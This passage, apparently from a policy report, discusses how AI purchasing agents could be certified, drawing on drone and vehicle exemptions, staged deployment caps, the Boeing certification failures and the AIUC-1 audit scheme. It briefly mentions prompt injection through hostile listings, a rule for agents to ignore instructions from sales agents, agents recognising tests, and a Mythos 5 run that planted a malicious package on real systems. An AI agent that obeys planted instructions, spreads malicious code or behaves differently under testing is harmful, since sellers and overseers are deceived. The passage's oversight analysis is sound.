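Suppose the rules for purchasing agents require the customer to confirm every payment above 100 euros. A certifier could waive this for a hospital's purchasing office, provided an employee checks each day's payments before the bank sends them. A company that instead holds every payment for an hour, so that the customer can cancel it, might obtain a finding of equivalent safety. If the rules did not mention sales agents, a special condition could require the purchasing agent to ignore any instructions in messages from those agents.

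Even within one country, regulators use the terms "waiver" and "exemption" in overlapping ways. FMCSA, the American truck safety regulator, can grant an exemption for up to five years. It must first take public comment and find that the exemption's terms would probably keep safety at the level its rules provide. Its waivers last no more than three months and need no public comment. The FAA, which regulates aviation, gives drone operators waivers that can last for years.

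### Drone waivers and the late Part 108

Part 107, the FAA's rulebook for small drones, normally requires the crew to keep the drone in sight. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that this heavily restricts how far drones can go. (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight.") An operator can apply for a waiver of this rule, and of others on a fixed list, by describing the planned flights and how it will keep them safe. The FAA grants the waiver if it finds that the flights can be safe under the waiver's terms, and it can add limits. For example, a waiver to inspect a pipeline might require a second person to watch for approaching aircraft.

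The FAA will not waive the line-of-sight rule for a company that carries other people's goods for payment, so drone delivery companies have to use exemptions and air carrier certificates instead. According to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026), seven drone operators have such a certificate.

The FAA writes special conditions for the aircraft itself when a novel design feature makes the existing airworthiness rules inadequate. These conditions must provide the same level of safety as those rules. In 2021, for example, the FAA issued special conditions for magniX's electric engines because it had written its engine rules for engines that burn fuel. Many of the dangers of AI agents are also new, so a certifier who began with rules for ordinary shopping software would probably need special conditions, to cover dangers such as planted instructions, more often than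 waivers.

Deciding each case separately is slow, and after enough similar decisions the exceptions become the rule in practice. The FAA's timeline runs from its first drone exemptions in 2014, through Part 107 in 2016, to exemptions for flights beyond line of sight in 2023. In August 2025 it proposed a new set of rules, Part 108. Qualified operators could then fly beyond line of sight without case-specific waivers, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In exchange, they would have to train their staff, keep detailed records and follow cybersecurity policies, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

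The FAA missed its deadline for the final rule, whether that was 1 February 2026, as DroneXL (2026) reports, or 2 April, as DLA Piper reports. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reports that the agency sent its text to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July. The office was still reviewing it in August, and the text was not yet public.

DroneXL attributes the delay to a proposal that would change which aircraft must give way when a drone meets a crewed plane at low altitude, which would affect the pilots who share that airspace. A waiver affects only people near one operation, and the FAA does not consult the public about individual Part 107 waivers. A general rule would change the duties of everyone who flies low, but they can object during the comment period, which the FAA reopened twice.

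### Nuro, Zoox and Part 555

An American carmaker whose design cannot meet a federal safety standard can ask NHTSA, the road safety agency, for an exemption under Part 555 of the transport regulations. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* gives four possible grounds:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help the maker develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
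- It would help the maker develop or test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering the vehicle's safety.
- The standard would keep a vehicle off the market even though its overall safety is at least equal to that of vehicles that comply.

Except in hardship cases, an NHTSA exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months and lasts no more than two years. The agency can renew it only after a new application and another public comment period. The cap is the same for every applicant, regardless of its evidence. RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers. If 2,500 taxis each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover almost exactly that distance, about 274 million miles, in two years.

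In February 2020 NHTSA granted an exemption for Nuro's R2X, a small delivery vehicle with no seats or driving controls. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice of grant of a petition for a temporary exemption* bases the decision on low emissions and equal overall safety. Nuro did not have to fit mirrors or a standard windscreen, or switch off the reversing camera's image after a set time, because these requirements do nothing for safety when nobody is inside. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Nuro could deploy no more than 5,000 vehicles during the two-year exemption, and had to report on its operations and contact the communities where the vehicles would drive.

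Advocates, a road safety group, wanted NHTSA to consider whether the R2X would brake for an object behind it. The agency refused, saying that writing suitable braking requirements would take too much research for an exemption covering so few vehicles, and that the small number would reduce the risk. It also said that the system's driving ability was irrelevant to the safety findings it had to make, although it required Nuro to report on that ability. The exemption therefore replaced the protection of mirrors and windscreens, and relied on the cap on vehicle numbers and Nuro's reports to deal with the driving.

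Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, first certified that its cars met every federal standard, although they lack traditional driving controls. NHTSA began investigating that claim in 2022, according to Just Auto. It closed the investigation in August 2025, when it granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and told the company to remove its claims of full compliance. The law sets no maximum number or period for this type of exemption, so NHTSA (2025) put its own limits in the approval letter:

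- The cars could use listed roads in Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, Nevada, but not in heavy rain, thick fog or ice.
- Zoox could not charge fares.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty, ready to make any car stop or pull over.
- Zoox had to report crashes and injuries within one business day. It had five days for lesser events, such as blocking a lane for over two minutes, and reported hard braking and lost connections monthly.
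- It could operate no more than 50 cars at a time until it had supplied a full month's report and other metrics, met NHTSA and "reasonably" considered the agency's feedback.

The cap of 50 did make the release gradual, but the letter did not say what results Zoox had to achieve that month. Zoox could have had several crashes and still met the condition. NHTSA's safeguard was its discretion to change, suspend or revoke the exemption.

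On 30 July 2026, five days before the demonstration exemption expired, NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, brakes and windows. It took effect the next day, runs until 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists conditions including remote assistants, monthly reports, notice of major software releases and a way for NHTSA to order every car to stop if the agency finds an imminent danger.

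None of the eight standards concerns how well a car drives itself. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the car's systems exceed the equivalent requirements, but the agency still wants to make sure the automated driving system "will operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA used an exemption request about wipers and windows to impose conditions on driving. A company that puts similar software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel needs no exemption and avoids those conditions, though it must still report crashes.

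The Zoox decision also applied NHTSA's reform of Part 555. NHTSA used to set conditions on exemptions rarely, and those it set applied for a vehicle's whole life. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that fixed conditions are impractical for software that improves and a service that expands to new places. Since June 2025, an exemption can require the maker to follow a separate "operational authorization", which NHTSA can change quickly. People in a city that the taxis enter in the second year may care much more about this authorization than about the vehicle's wipers. The public can comment on an application for an exemption, but the notice describes no comment period for later authorizations.

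The reform is in use but unfinished. The new guidance for applicants is interim, and NHTSA invited comments on it for 30 days from 31 July 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* also announced an interim rule that lets the agency exempt cars built before an exemption takes effect. The agency is revising the standards themselves, and thinks individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. Without exemptions, it would have no occasion to impose conditions like Zoox's, unless by then it has finished the driving standards it began work on in March 2026. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes bills in Congress to change the exemption process, but Baker Donelson says efforts there appear to have stalled.

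### Europe's provisional approvals and trials

A new type of car normally cannot be approved in the European Union if its technology conflicts with the EU's rules, but Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 allows exceptions. The maker must explain why the technology is incompatible with a rule and supply test results showing that it protects people and the environment at least as well. A national authority can then approve the car, but only if the European Commission authorises the approval.

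While the Commission decides, the authority can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, though other member states may accept it. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later, but the maker can still sell cars built under it before then in the countries that accepted it. If the Commission agrees, it may cap the number of vehicles, and the approval must last at least three years. The six months make sense for a carmaker with cars in stock, but an agent's operator has no stock and can switch the agent off in a minute, so a refusal could take effect the same day.

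The AI Act has one exception for emergencies and another for trials. Under Article 46, a national authority can allow a high-risk AI system onto the market for a limited period while its conformity assessment is being completed. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, and there must be an exceptional reason, such as public security or protecting life and health. A commercial deadline does not qualify. In urgent cases, police or civil protection services can use the system first and apply afterwards, but if the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

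Article 60 allows developers to test systems for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, in real conditions. The developer submits a plan, which counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise. A test may last six months and may be extended once for another six. Test subjects must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests, and may withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

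A purchasing agent is probably not on the list, so its developer would not need Article 60. The article's conditions would still be a good model for a trial, except that the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. A job applicant whose application the system ranks clearly participates, but this is less clear for a seller who receives a message from a stranger's agent, because the seller is taking part in a sale and may never learn that it was also a test.

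The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers work under a plan agreed with the authority. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable to anyone its experiment harms.

### The argument for starting early

The argument for interim approval assumes that some evidence can be gathered only through use, that limiting use limits harm, and that someone will act on the results.

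Some evidence can be gathered only in use, because agents can recognise tests and the sellers in a mock marketplace may be unlike real ones. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the British transport department commissioned, would tie each approval of a low-speed automated vehicle to a particular route or area and require much of the testing to take place there. A vehicle tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not start work in Milton Keynes. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be to approve it one marketplace at a time.

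A company could also use this premise as an excuse to skip cheaper checks before deployment. Patchett and colleagues proposed "virtual certification" for drones, in which engineers connect the drone's actual decision-making software to a simulated aircraft and environment. They doubted that anyone would ever certify a drone on such evidence, but expected it to show where real tests should concentrate. An applicant for interim approval should therefore name the questions that only real use can answer. These include how private sellers respond to haggling, but not whether the agent ever pays twice, because engineers can verify the payment software beforehand.

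Limiting the number of units in use limits harm as long as the damage each unit can do is also limited. Fifty taxis endanger only the people near them. Software can reach further, as when a single run of Mythos 5 put a malicious package on 15 real systems. Capping the number of tasks the purchasing agent performs would do little to limit harm without the spending caps and message limits that keep each task small.

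A small trial also puts the risk on particular people, who have rarely agreed to it. Zoox had to tell passengers about the exemption before they boarded, so they could choose another taxi. It planned to inform pedestrians and other drivers through general publicity, such as press releases and community outreach. The purchasing agent could do better by writing only to sellers who had agreed to take part. A marketplace could invite sellers to join the trial, with guaranteed compensation for losses. Volunteers may be more patient and experienced than most sellers, so the agent would probably perform better with them than it would with others. But it makes sense to start with volunteers, when the company knows least, and include other sellers later, with clear notice and an easy way to refuse.

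The hardest premise to guarantee is that someone will act on the results, because nobody can act on an unreported harm. Before its 2021 order on crash reports, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automated driving haphazardly, from sources such as the press. From June to December 2025, under the order's latest version, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous the vehicles are, because they do not include the distance driven. By July 2026, NHTSA's discussions with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls, which suggests that compulsory reports lead to repairs. Operators of web agents have no comparable duty in most places, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia what its agent had done.

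Reports should include near misses. HORIBA MIRA gives the example of a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian who happens not to step into the road. Nobody is hurt, but the same failure could kill another pedestrian, and such failures are far more common than collisions. For the purchasing agent, the company could count every false promise that a filter blocks before it reaches a seller.

Permissions can also become routine. NHTSA justified the Nuro exemption partly by saying that the experience would inform later rules, but it announced work on driving standards for automated vehicles only six years later. The delay may have been sensible while the technology was changing quickly. Still, an exemption is easy to renew when it causes no visible harm, and the harm may go unnoticed because only strangers suffer it. The law usefully makes renewal harder by requiring a fresh application. Similarly,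 an interim approval for the purchasing agent could expire after eight months, and the certifier could be required to publish the trial's findings before renewing it.

### A stepped cap for the purchasing agent

The rule of three offers a way to decide how many tasks the agent may perform each month. After *N* clean runs, the agent's rate of serious harm is at most 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. If it then performs *M* tasks in a month, it should cause at most 3*M*/*N* serious harms on average. At full volume the agent's limit allows ten a month, so the cap is

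*M* = 10*N*/3.

The company has 3,000 clean trial purchases, which allow 10,000 tasks in the first month. If these are also clean, *N* rises to 13,000 and the cap for the second month is about 43,000. If the following months are clean too, the caps for the third and fourth are about 188,000 and 814,000. By the fifth month *N* is over a million, and the agent can run at its full volume of 1,000,000 tasks. The caps grow this fast because each clean month multiplies *N* by about 4.3.

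Sellers as a group therefore face no more risk in the first month, when little is known about the agent, than the certifier would accept at full volume. However, ten is an average, so an agent with the worst rate consistent with its record would have about a 42% chance of causing more than ten serious harms in a month.

The calculation assumes that the company does not change the agent during the schedule, although it will want to fix problems. The mix of tasks must also stay the same, or the company could spend a month buying from large shops and count the results as evidence about private sellers. Harm per task must not rise with volume, but congestion makes it rise, so the company needs separate load tests before each step. The company must also learn of every harm before it calculates the next cap.

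The table shows how the schedule changes if the certifier corrects for some of these problems. All the caps assume that no one reports a serious harm.

| Month | Basic rule | Reports arrive a month late | Examiners miss half the harms | Six reviews share the 5% risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 43,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 188,000 | 43,000 | 36,000 | 60,000 |
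| 4 | 814,000 | 77,000 | 95,000 | 185,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 221,000 | 253,000 | 570,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 477,000 | 674,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second column of caps, the certifier counts only tasks that are at least a month old, because sellers may take weeks to complain. This adds two months to the schedule, but the short delay seems worthwhile to find out how the tasks turned out.

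The last column deals with repeated reviews of the results. Under the strictest version of the rule, in which a single serious harm ends the schedule, repeated reviews do not increase the risk of wrongly raising an agent's cap. An agent has less than a 5% chance of arriving with a clean record at the first review where it is too dangerous for its next cap. It would need that same clean record to reach any later review, so the chance that it ever receives a cap for which it is too dangerous is also below 5%.

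The protection weakens if the company may continue after a harm or restart its count after a repair, because each review then gives a dangerous agent another chance to look safe. To correct for this, the certifier could apply a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% risk equally among the six reviews. That raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.8 and delays full volume by one month.

### What one serious harm should trigger

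The schedule requires an agent to complete more than a million tasks by the end of the fourth month. Even an agent ten times as safe as its limit requires has only about a 35% chance of doing so without causing a serious harm. Before the company has customers who depend on the agent, the certifier should decide what will happen if the agent causes one.

Recalculating the cap is not enough. Suppose one seller suffers a serious harm in the first month. One harm in 13,000 runs puts the upper limit on the harm rate at about one in 2,700, which would allow about 27,000 tasks in the second month, nearly triple the first month's cap. The arithmetic is correct, because the month also produced 9,999 tasks without a serious harm, but it assumes the harm was random. If the harm has a specific cause, such as a new listing format that makes the agent misread bank details, it may happen to every seller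 who uses that format.

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox taxi and a car collided in Las Vegas. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Zoox paused operations for several days and updated its software, which could wrongly predict what another vehicle would do after slowly approaching from the side and stopping. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles because they could all make the same mistake.

For the purchasing agent, a reasonable rule would be:

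1. The company immediately stops the kind of task that caused the harm, or all tasks if it cannot tell which kind is affected.
2. Within one business day, it informs the certifier and the seller, and starts compensating the seller.
3. The cap does not rise until the certifier accepts an explanation of the cause.
4. If the repair changes how the agent writes to sellers, the count for those tasks goes back to a fresh trial of 3,000.
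5. A severe event, such as one that defrauds hundreds of people, ends the interim approval.

Rules this strict give the company a reason to overlook harms or understate them, for example by valuing a seller's loss at 199 euros when 200 would count as serious. The marketplace should therefore receive complaints directly, and the certifier should decide how serious they are. The company should lose its approval if it conceals a harm, but face only a delay if it reports the harm honestly.

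## Who issues the certificate

When an agent harms a seller during an interim approval, the certifier decides how serious the harm was and whether the agent may keep operating. That decision affects the seller, but the company applied for the approval and probably paid for it. A certifier therefore needs the expertise to understand the agent, access to the evidence, independence from the applicant and the power to refuse, and no candidate is strong on all four.

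| Certifier | Expertise | Access | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the agent best, but may share its designers' blind spots | Complete | None | Can hold back its own product, at its own expense |
| A private auditor that the developer pays | Sees many companies' agents | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the developer can take its business elsewhere | Can withhold a certificate, but usually cannot stop a launch |
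| A standards body that the industry funds | Can borrow engineers from its members | Whatever members must provide under its rules | Better from any one company than from the industry | Can expel a member, which matters if companies need membership to trade |
| A public authority | Often short of specialists | Can demand evidence if the law lets it | Strong from the applicant, weaker from politicians | Can forbid release if the law requires its approval |

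The potential certifiers who know most about an agent also have the most to gain from approving it. Most real schemes therefore split the work among several bodies, and they can fail where one body relies on another.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every detail of a new airliner, so American law lets it delegate some of the work. At Boeing, a unit of employees paid by the company examined evidence and made findings on the FAA's behalf.

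The 737 MAX, an update of an airliner from the 1960s, had new software called MCAS. It pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016, late in the aircraft's development. The software could now act at low speeds and move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time, instead of 0.6. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. As a result, the training materials for American airlines left out MCAS.

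The US House transportation committee investigated the crashes and published its final report in September 2020. The report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did delegated work said they felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

On paper, the arrangement met a certifier's needs by combining the expertise and access of Boeing's employees with the FAA's independence and power to refuse. But the FAA could not use that power properly on a feature it did not fully understand, and the people best placed to explain the feature worked for the applicant.

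Congress reformed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new member of a delegated unit, and company managers face penalties for interfering with a member's work. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. For critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the finding.

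These reforms reduced the pressure on employees without removing it. An expert panel set up by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit still left some opportunities for retaliation, though fewer than before. The FAA has also been cautious about returning work to Boeing. In September 2025 it let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

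A certifier of AI agents would have to delegate too, since no authority could run hundreds of thousands of trial purchases for every applicant. The applicant's engineers could run the trials if the certifier chose the scenarios and received the raw logs. The applicant would also have to report every change to what the agent can do, including changes that seem small. Boeing's change to MCAS in effect widened the range of conditions in which the same software could act, and an update that lets a purchasing agent message more sellers, more often, would be a similar change.

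### How AIUC-1 works

Private auditors already certify agents. The AIUC-1 standard belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that combines certification with insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised 15 million dollars from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six domains. The domain descriptions below are based on *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised. The questions show how the domains might apply to the purchasing agent.

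| Domain | What the assessment covers | A question for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access controls and safeguards against leaks | Can a stranger extract a seller's address from it? |
| Security | Attacks such as planted instructions, and who has access | Can a hostile listing redirect it? |
| Safety | Tests for harmful outputs, with human review of flagged ones | Does it threaten a seller who refuses an offer? |
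| Reliability | False statements and unauthorised use of tools | Does it claim to have paid when it has not? |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval procedures and plans for failures | Who stops it, and who tells the seller? |
| Society | Safeguards against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security | Could someone use it to attack a marketplace? |

An applicant first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and help close them. AIUC then attacks the agent with test scenarios to see whether it leaks data, makes things up or misuses its tools. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence against the standard. Schellman says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

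AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses the risk of an unauthorised refund to show how controls and tests work together. The applicant has to show that the agent can call only approved tools, that limits apply to its transactions, and that a log records each call. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report records what the tester found, what the applicant fixed and what risk remains.

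In that example, the institution that uses the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This makes sense for a bank that would lose its own money through a mistaken refund. With the purchasing agent, the company would be accepting a risk that falls largely on sellers.

AIUC performs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while auditors collect evidence and write reports. BSI offers to audit an applicant's operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and other firms have since joined. The American accounting firm Sensiba announced in November that it had received full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a maker of AI customer service software (Sensiba, 2026).

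AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, which suits frequently changing software clearly better than a yearly audit. Schellman (2026) says that certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the number above 5,000. If an agent passed 5,000 independent scenarios without a failure, its failure rate on similar attacks could still be as high as one in 1,667 by the rule of three. Mindgard, which sells testing software itself, points out that many of the scenarios are variants of one another, so the true upper limit is higher. It also says that AIUC publishes no procedure for what happens after an agent fails a quarterly test. Buyers therefore cannot tell from the rules whether or when such an agent would lose its certificate.

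Insurance is the other half of AIUC's business. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes the first policy, which AIUC arranged for the voice software company ElevenLabs with backing from traditional insurers. It covers data leaks and financial losses that result when an agent makes something up.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the much older American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2. In this widely used examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over areas such as security. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that the joint offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly tests. According to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review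 of the business risk of AI systems and agents.

The accountants have long worked under professional rules on independence, and many companies already buy their examinations. But neither Desai nor Bramwell describes any change to AIUC's own roles. "Business risk" also ordinarily means risk to the business, so forty unwanted messages to a seller count as one only if the seller, the marketplace or a regulator makes the company pay for them.

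### One company in four roles

Zeltser, a security executive who has long written about compliance certificates, says the main objection to AIUC-1 is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at each step. A company in this position that wants more customers can make the standard easier, test less harshly or overlook a weak result, and no other body in the chain has the authority to stop it.

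AIUC also accredits its own auditors, whereas for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for management systems, separate accreditation bodies check the firms that issue certificates. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, according to Zeltser, so the company seeking the certificate decides which of its systems to submit and with what tools and data. The company also picks its auditor, and auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be quick and agreeable.

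Zeltser compares a company paying for its own agent's certificate with bond issuers paying credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those payments contributed to inflated ratings. Investors relied on the ratings without having chosen the agency, just as a seller would have to rely on a certificate that the purchasing agent's company had bought.

AIUC's staff help an applicant develop its missing safeguards and then test whether those safeguards work, which deserves as much attention as the insurance. Desai, who runs Schellman, writes that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. She was writing about frontier AI companies, but her point also applies to AIUC. Schellman says its own staff only assess and give no advice. This protects the audit from the conflict, but not the technical tests, which AIUC's staff run.

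AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would have to cover losses on the agents it certifies. In principle this is a strong answer, because a rating agency could collect its fee and leave investors with the losses, whereas an insurer that approves a dangerous agent has to pay for the damage.

How well this answer works depends on who pays the insurance claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, a partner such as Beazley carries the risk, and AIUC earns a commission that may rise when claims are low.

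Suppose, to use invented figures, that a certified customer brings AIUC 40,000 dollars a year in fees, 15,000 in commission and a bonus of 5,000 if there are no large claims. Turning the customer away costs AIUC 60,000 dollars. If AIUC approves the agent and it has a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of a million dollars, the expected cost is 100,000 dollars to the insurer but only 500 to AIUC, a tenth of its bonus. An insurer that kept losing money would eventually stop working with AIUC, which could destroy AIUC's business, but this would happen only after the insurer had noticed a pattern.

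Insurance also gives no reason to prevent harms that nobody claims for. No seller would file a claim over the half-minute she loses to a needless message. Even a seller who lost 200 euros might not know whose agent had misled her, or that any insurance policy existed.

In its filing, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". If most shopping agents passed one company's library of scenarios, a gap in that library would leave all of them exposed to the same attack.

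### Whether certified agents fail less

No one appears to have published a comparison of failures among certified and uncertified agents. AIUC, Schellman, BSI and Sensiba explain what the assessment involves but do not report how often certified agents later cause harm. This gap is understandable because AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, but it means that claims about the certificate's value rest on the scheme's design.

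Even a large difference in incident rates between certified and uncertified agents could be misleading. Mindgard describes the early adopters as large companies with mature security. Suppose their certified agents cause 5 incidents per million tasks, and other companies' agents cause 20. If the adopters' agents caused only 6 before certification, then certification explains at most 1 of the 15 incidents in the difference. A fairer comparison would follow the same agents before and after certification, alongside similar agents whose owners were still waiting for an assessment.

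AIUC could publish some useful figures much sooner, such as how many applicants it has refused, how many agents have failed a quarterly test and how many certificates it has withdrawn. A scheme that never refused anyone would have to show that it attracted only excellent applicants or helped all its applicants improve until they passed, because a scheme with no standards would produce the same figure. Data on insurance claims would also help, although claims leave out most harm to strangers.

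### Rules for the auditors

The question of who may audit AI became more pressing on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models through internal controls, an internal team checks that these work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

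The agreement names no auditors. According to National Law Review, it also doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires, how they should test or whether anyone must publish the results. Kumari reports in *US AI accord* that the agreement sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

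Desai calls this a giant loophole, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor makes a similar case and adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

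Both critics make their living from audits, and Desai discloses that Schellman sells the kind of assurance her article discusses. Strict entry requirements would probably bring such firms more work and keep out cheaper rivals. The critics are still right that the rules are missing, as anyone can see from the one-page accord. Their remedy needs more caution, because accreditation might favour established audit firms over small groups of researchers who are better at finding out what a model will do. Desai herself says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals can both contribute, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

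National Law Review considers the omissions understandable in such a short agreement, and says that an auditor chosen by the company can still do meaningful work. That is reasonable for finding faults the company wants to fix, but less reassuring when the auditor finds something that would delay a profitable release. The accord also asks auditors to assess a company's controls, so a favorable report would not certify that a particular agent is fit to deal with the public.

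The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before performing certain AI audits, and would let the public report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. This would give a cheated seller somewhere to complain about a careless auditor, though enrolment alone would not prove that an auditor was competent.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI systems. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damaged property, which was meant to reward developers for submitting to outside checks. This would be bad for other users if the certifier was lenient, because they would suffer the harm and then find it harder to sue.

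The idea behind such bills owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposes "regulatory markets" in which governments license private regulators and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a developer who can choose among several certifiers has the same hold over them as a client has over an auditor. It argues for liability insurance instead, because insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment. They would then have a stronger reason for care than AIUC has if AIUC only earns commission, but liability insurance would still miss harms too small to bring to court.

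### A body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and their fees fund it. FINRA examines these firms and can fine or expel those that break its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and reviews its rules and penalties.

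The FINRA model addresses the worst weakness of private auditing, because a brokerage firm that dislikes its examiner cannot hire a more lenient one. Fees from the whole industry can also pay for specialists whom a government department could not afford. And FINRA can demand records from its members, which an auditor can do only if its contract allows it.

The industry body that regulates stockbrokers gets its power from the law. Brokers fear expulsion because an expelled firm can hardly stay in business, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its agents. An industry body may also come to share its members' views. Large developers could support rules that suit their own products and that a small competitor cannot afford to follow, so people outside the industry, including representatives of sellers and marketplaces, would need voting seats on its board.

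FINRA's record also shows the danger of a narrow scope. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA considered outside its jurisdiction. An AI body with authority only over models might similarly approve a developer's model while an agent that another company had built on it was cheating sellers.

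### What NIST and BSI offer

Any certifier needs requirements to certify against. NIST writes many of the technical standards that American companies rely on, and it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work on agents includes a request for information on their security and a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. In both, NIST asks the industry for ideas but sets no requirement that an agent could pass or fail, so nobody can certify an agent against either document.

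The work could still matter to other users, because a marketplace cannot limit agents that it cannot identify. A common standard for an agent's identity would be fairly easy to test, and it might be a better starting point than a general standard for good conduct.

NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework is guidance for organisations and, as Zeltser notes, offers no direct path to certification. A private body can nevertheless refer to it in a certificate of its own. BSI, Britain's national standards body, does this in one of three schemes that it launched on 14 October 2026, which Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes:

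- **High-risk biometric systems.** BSI reviews a developer's technical documents and quality management against the EU's AI Act. This covers systems that identify people remotely or try to recognise their emotions.
- **Applications of language models.** BSI tests whether a finished product such as a chatbot gives correct, relevant and consistent answers. The customer receives an evaluation.
- **Risk management for a product.** BSI assesses how well the developer identifies and controls the product's risks, using the NIST framework and an ISO/IEC standard. A successful applicant receives a certificate and may display BSI's Mark of Trust.

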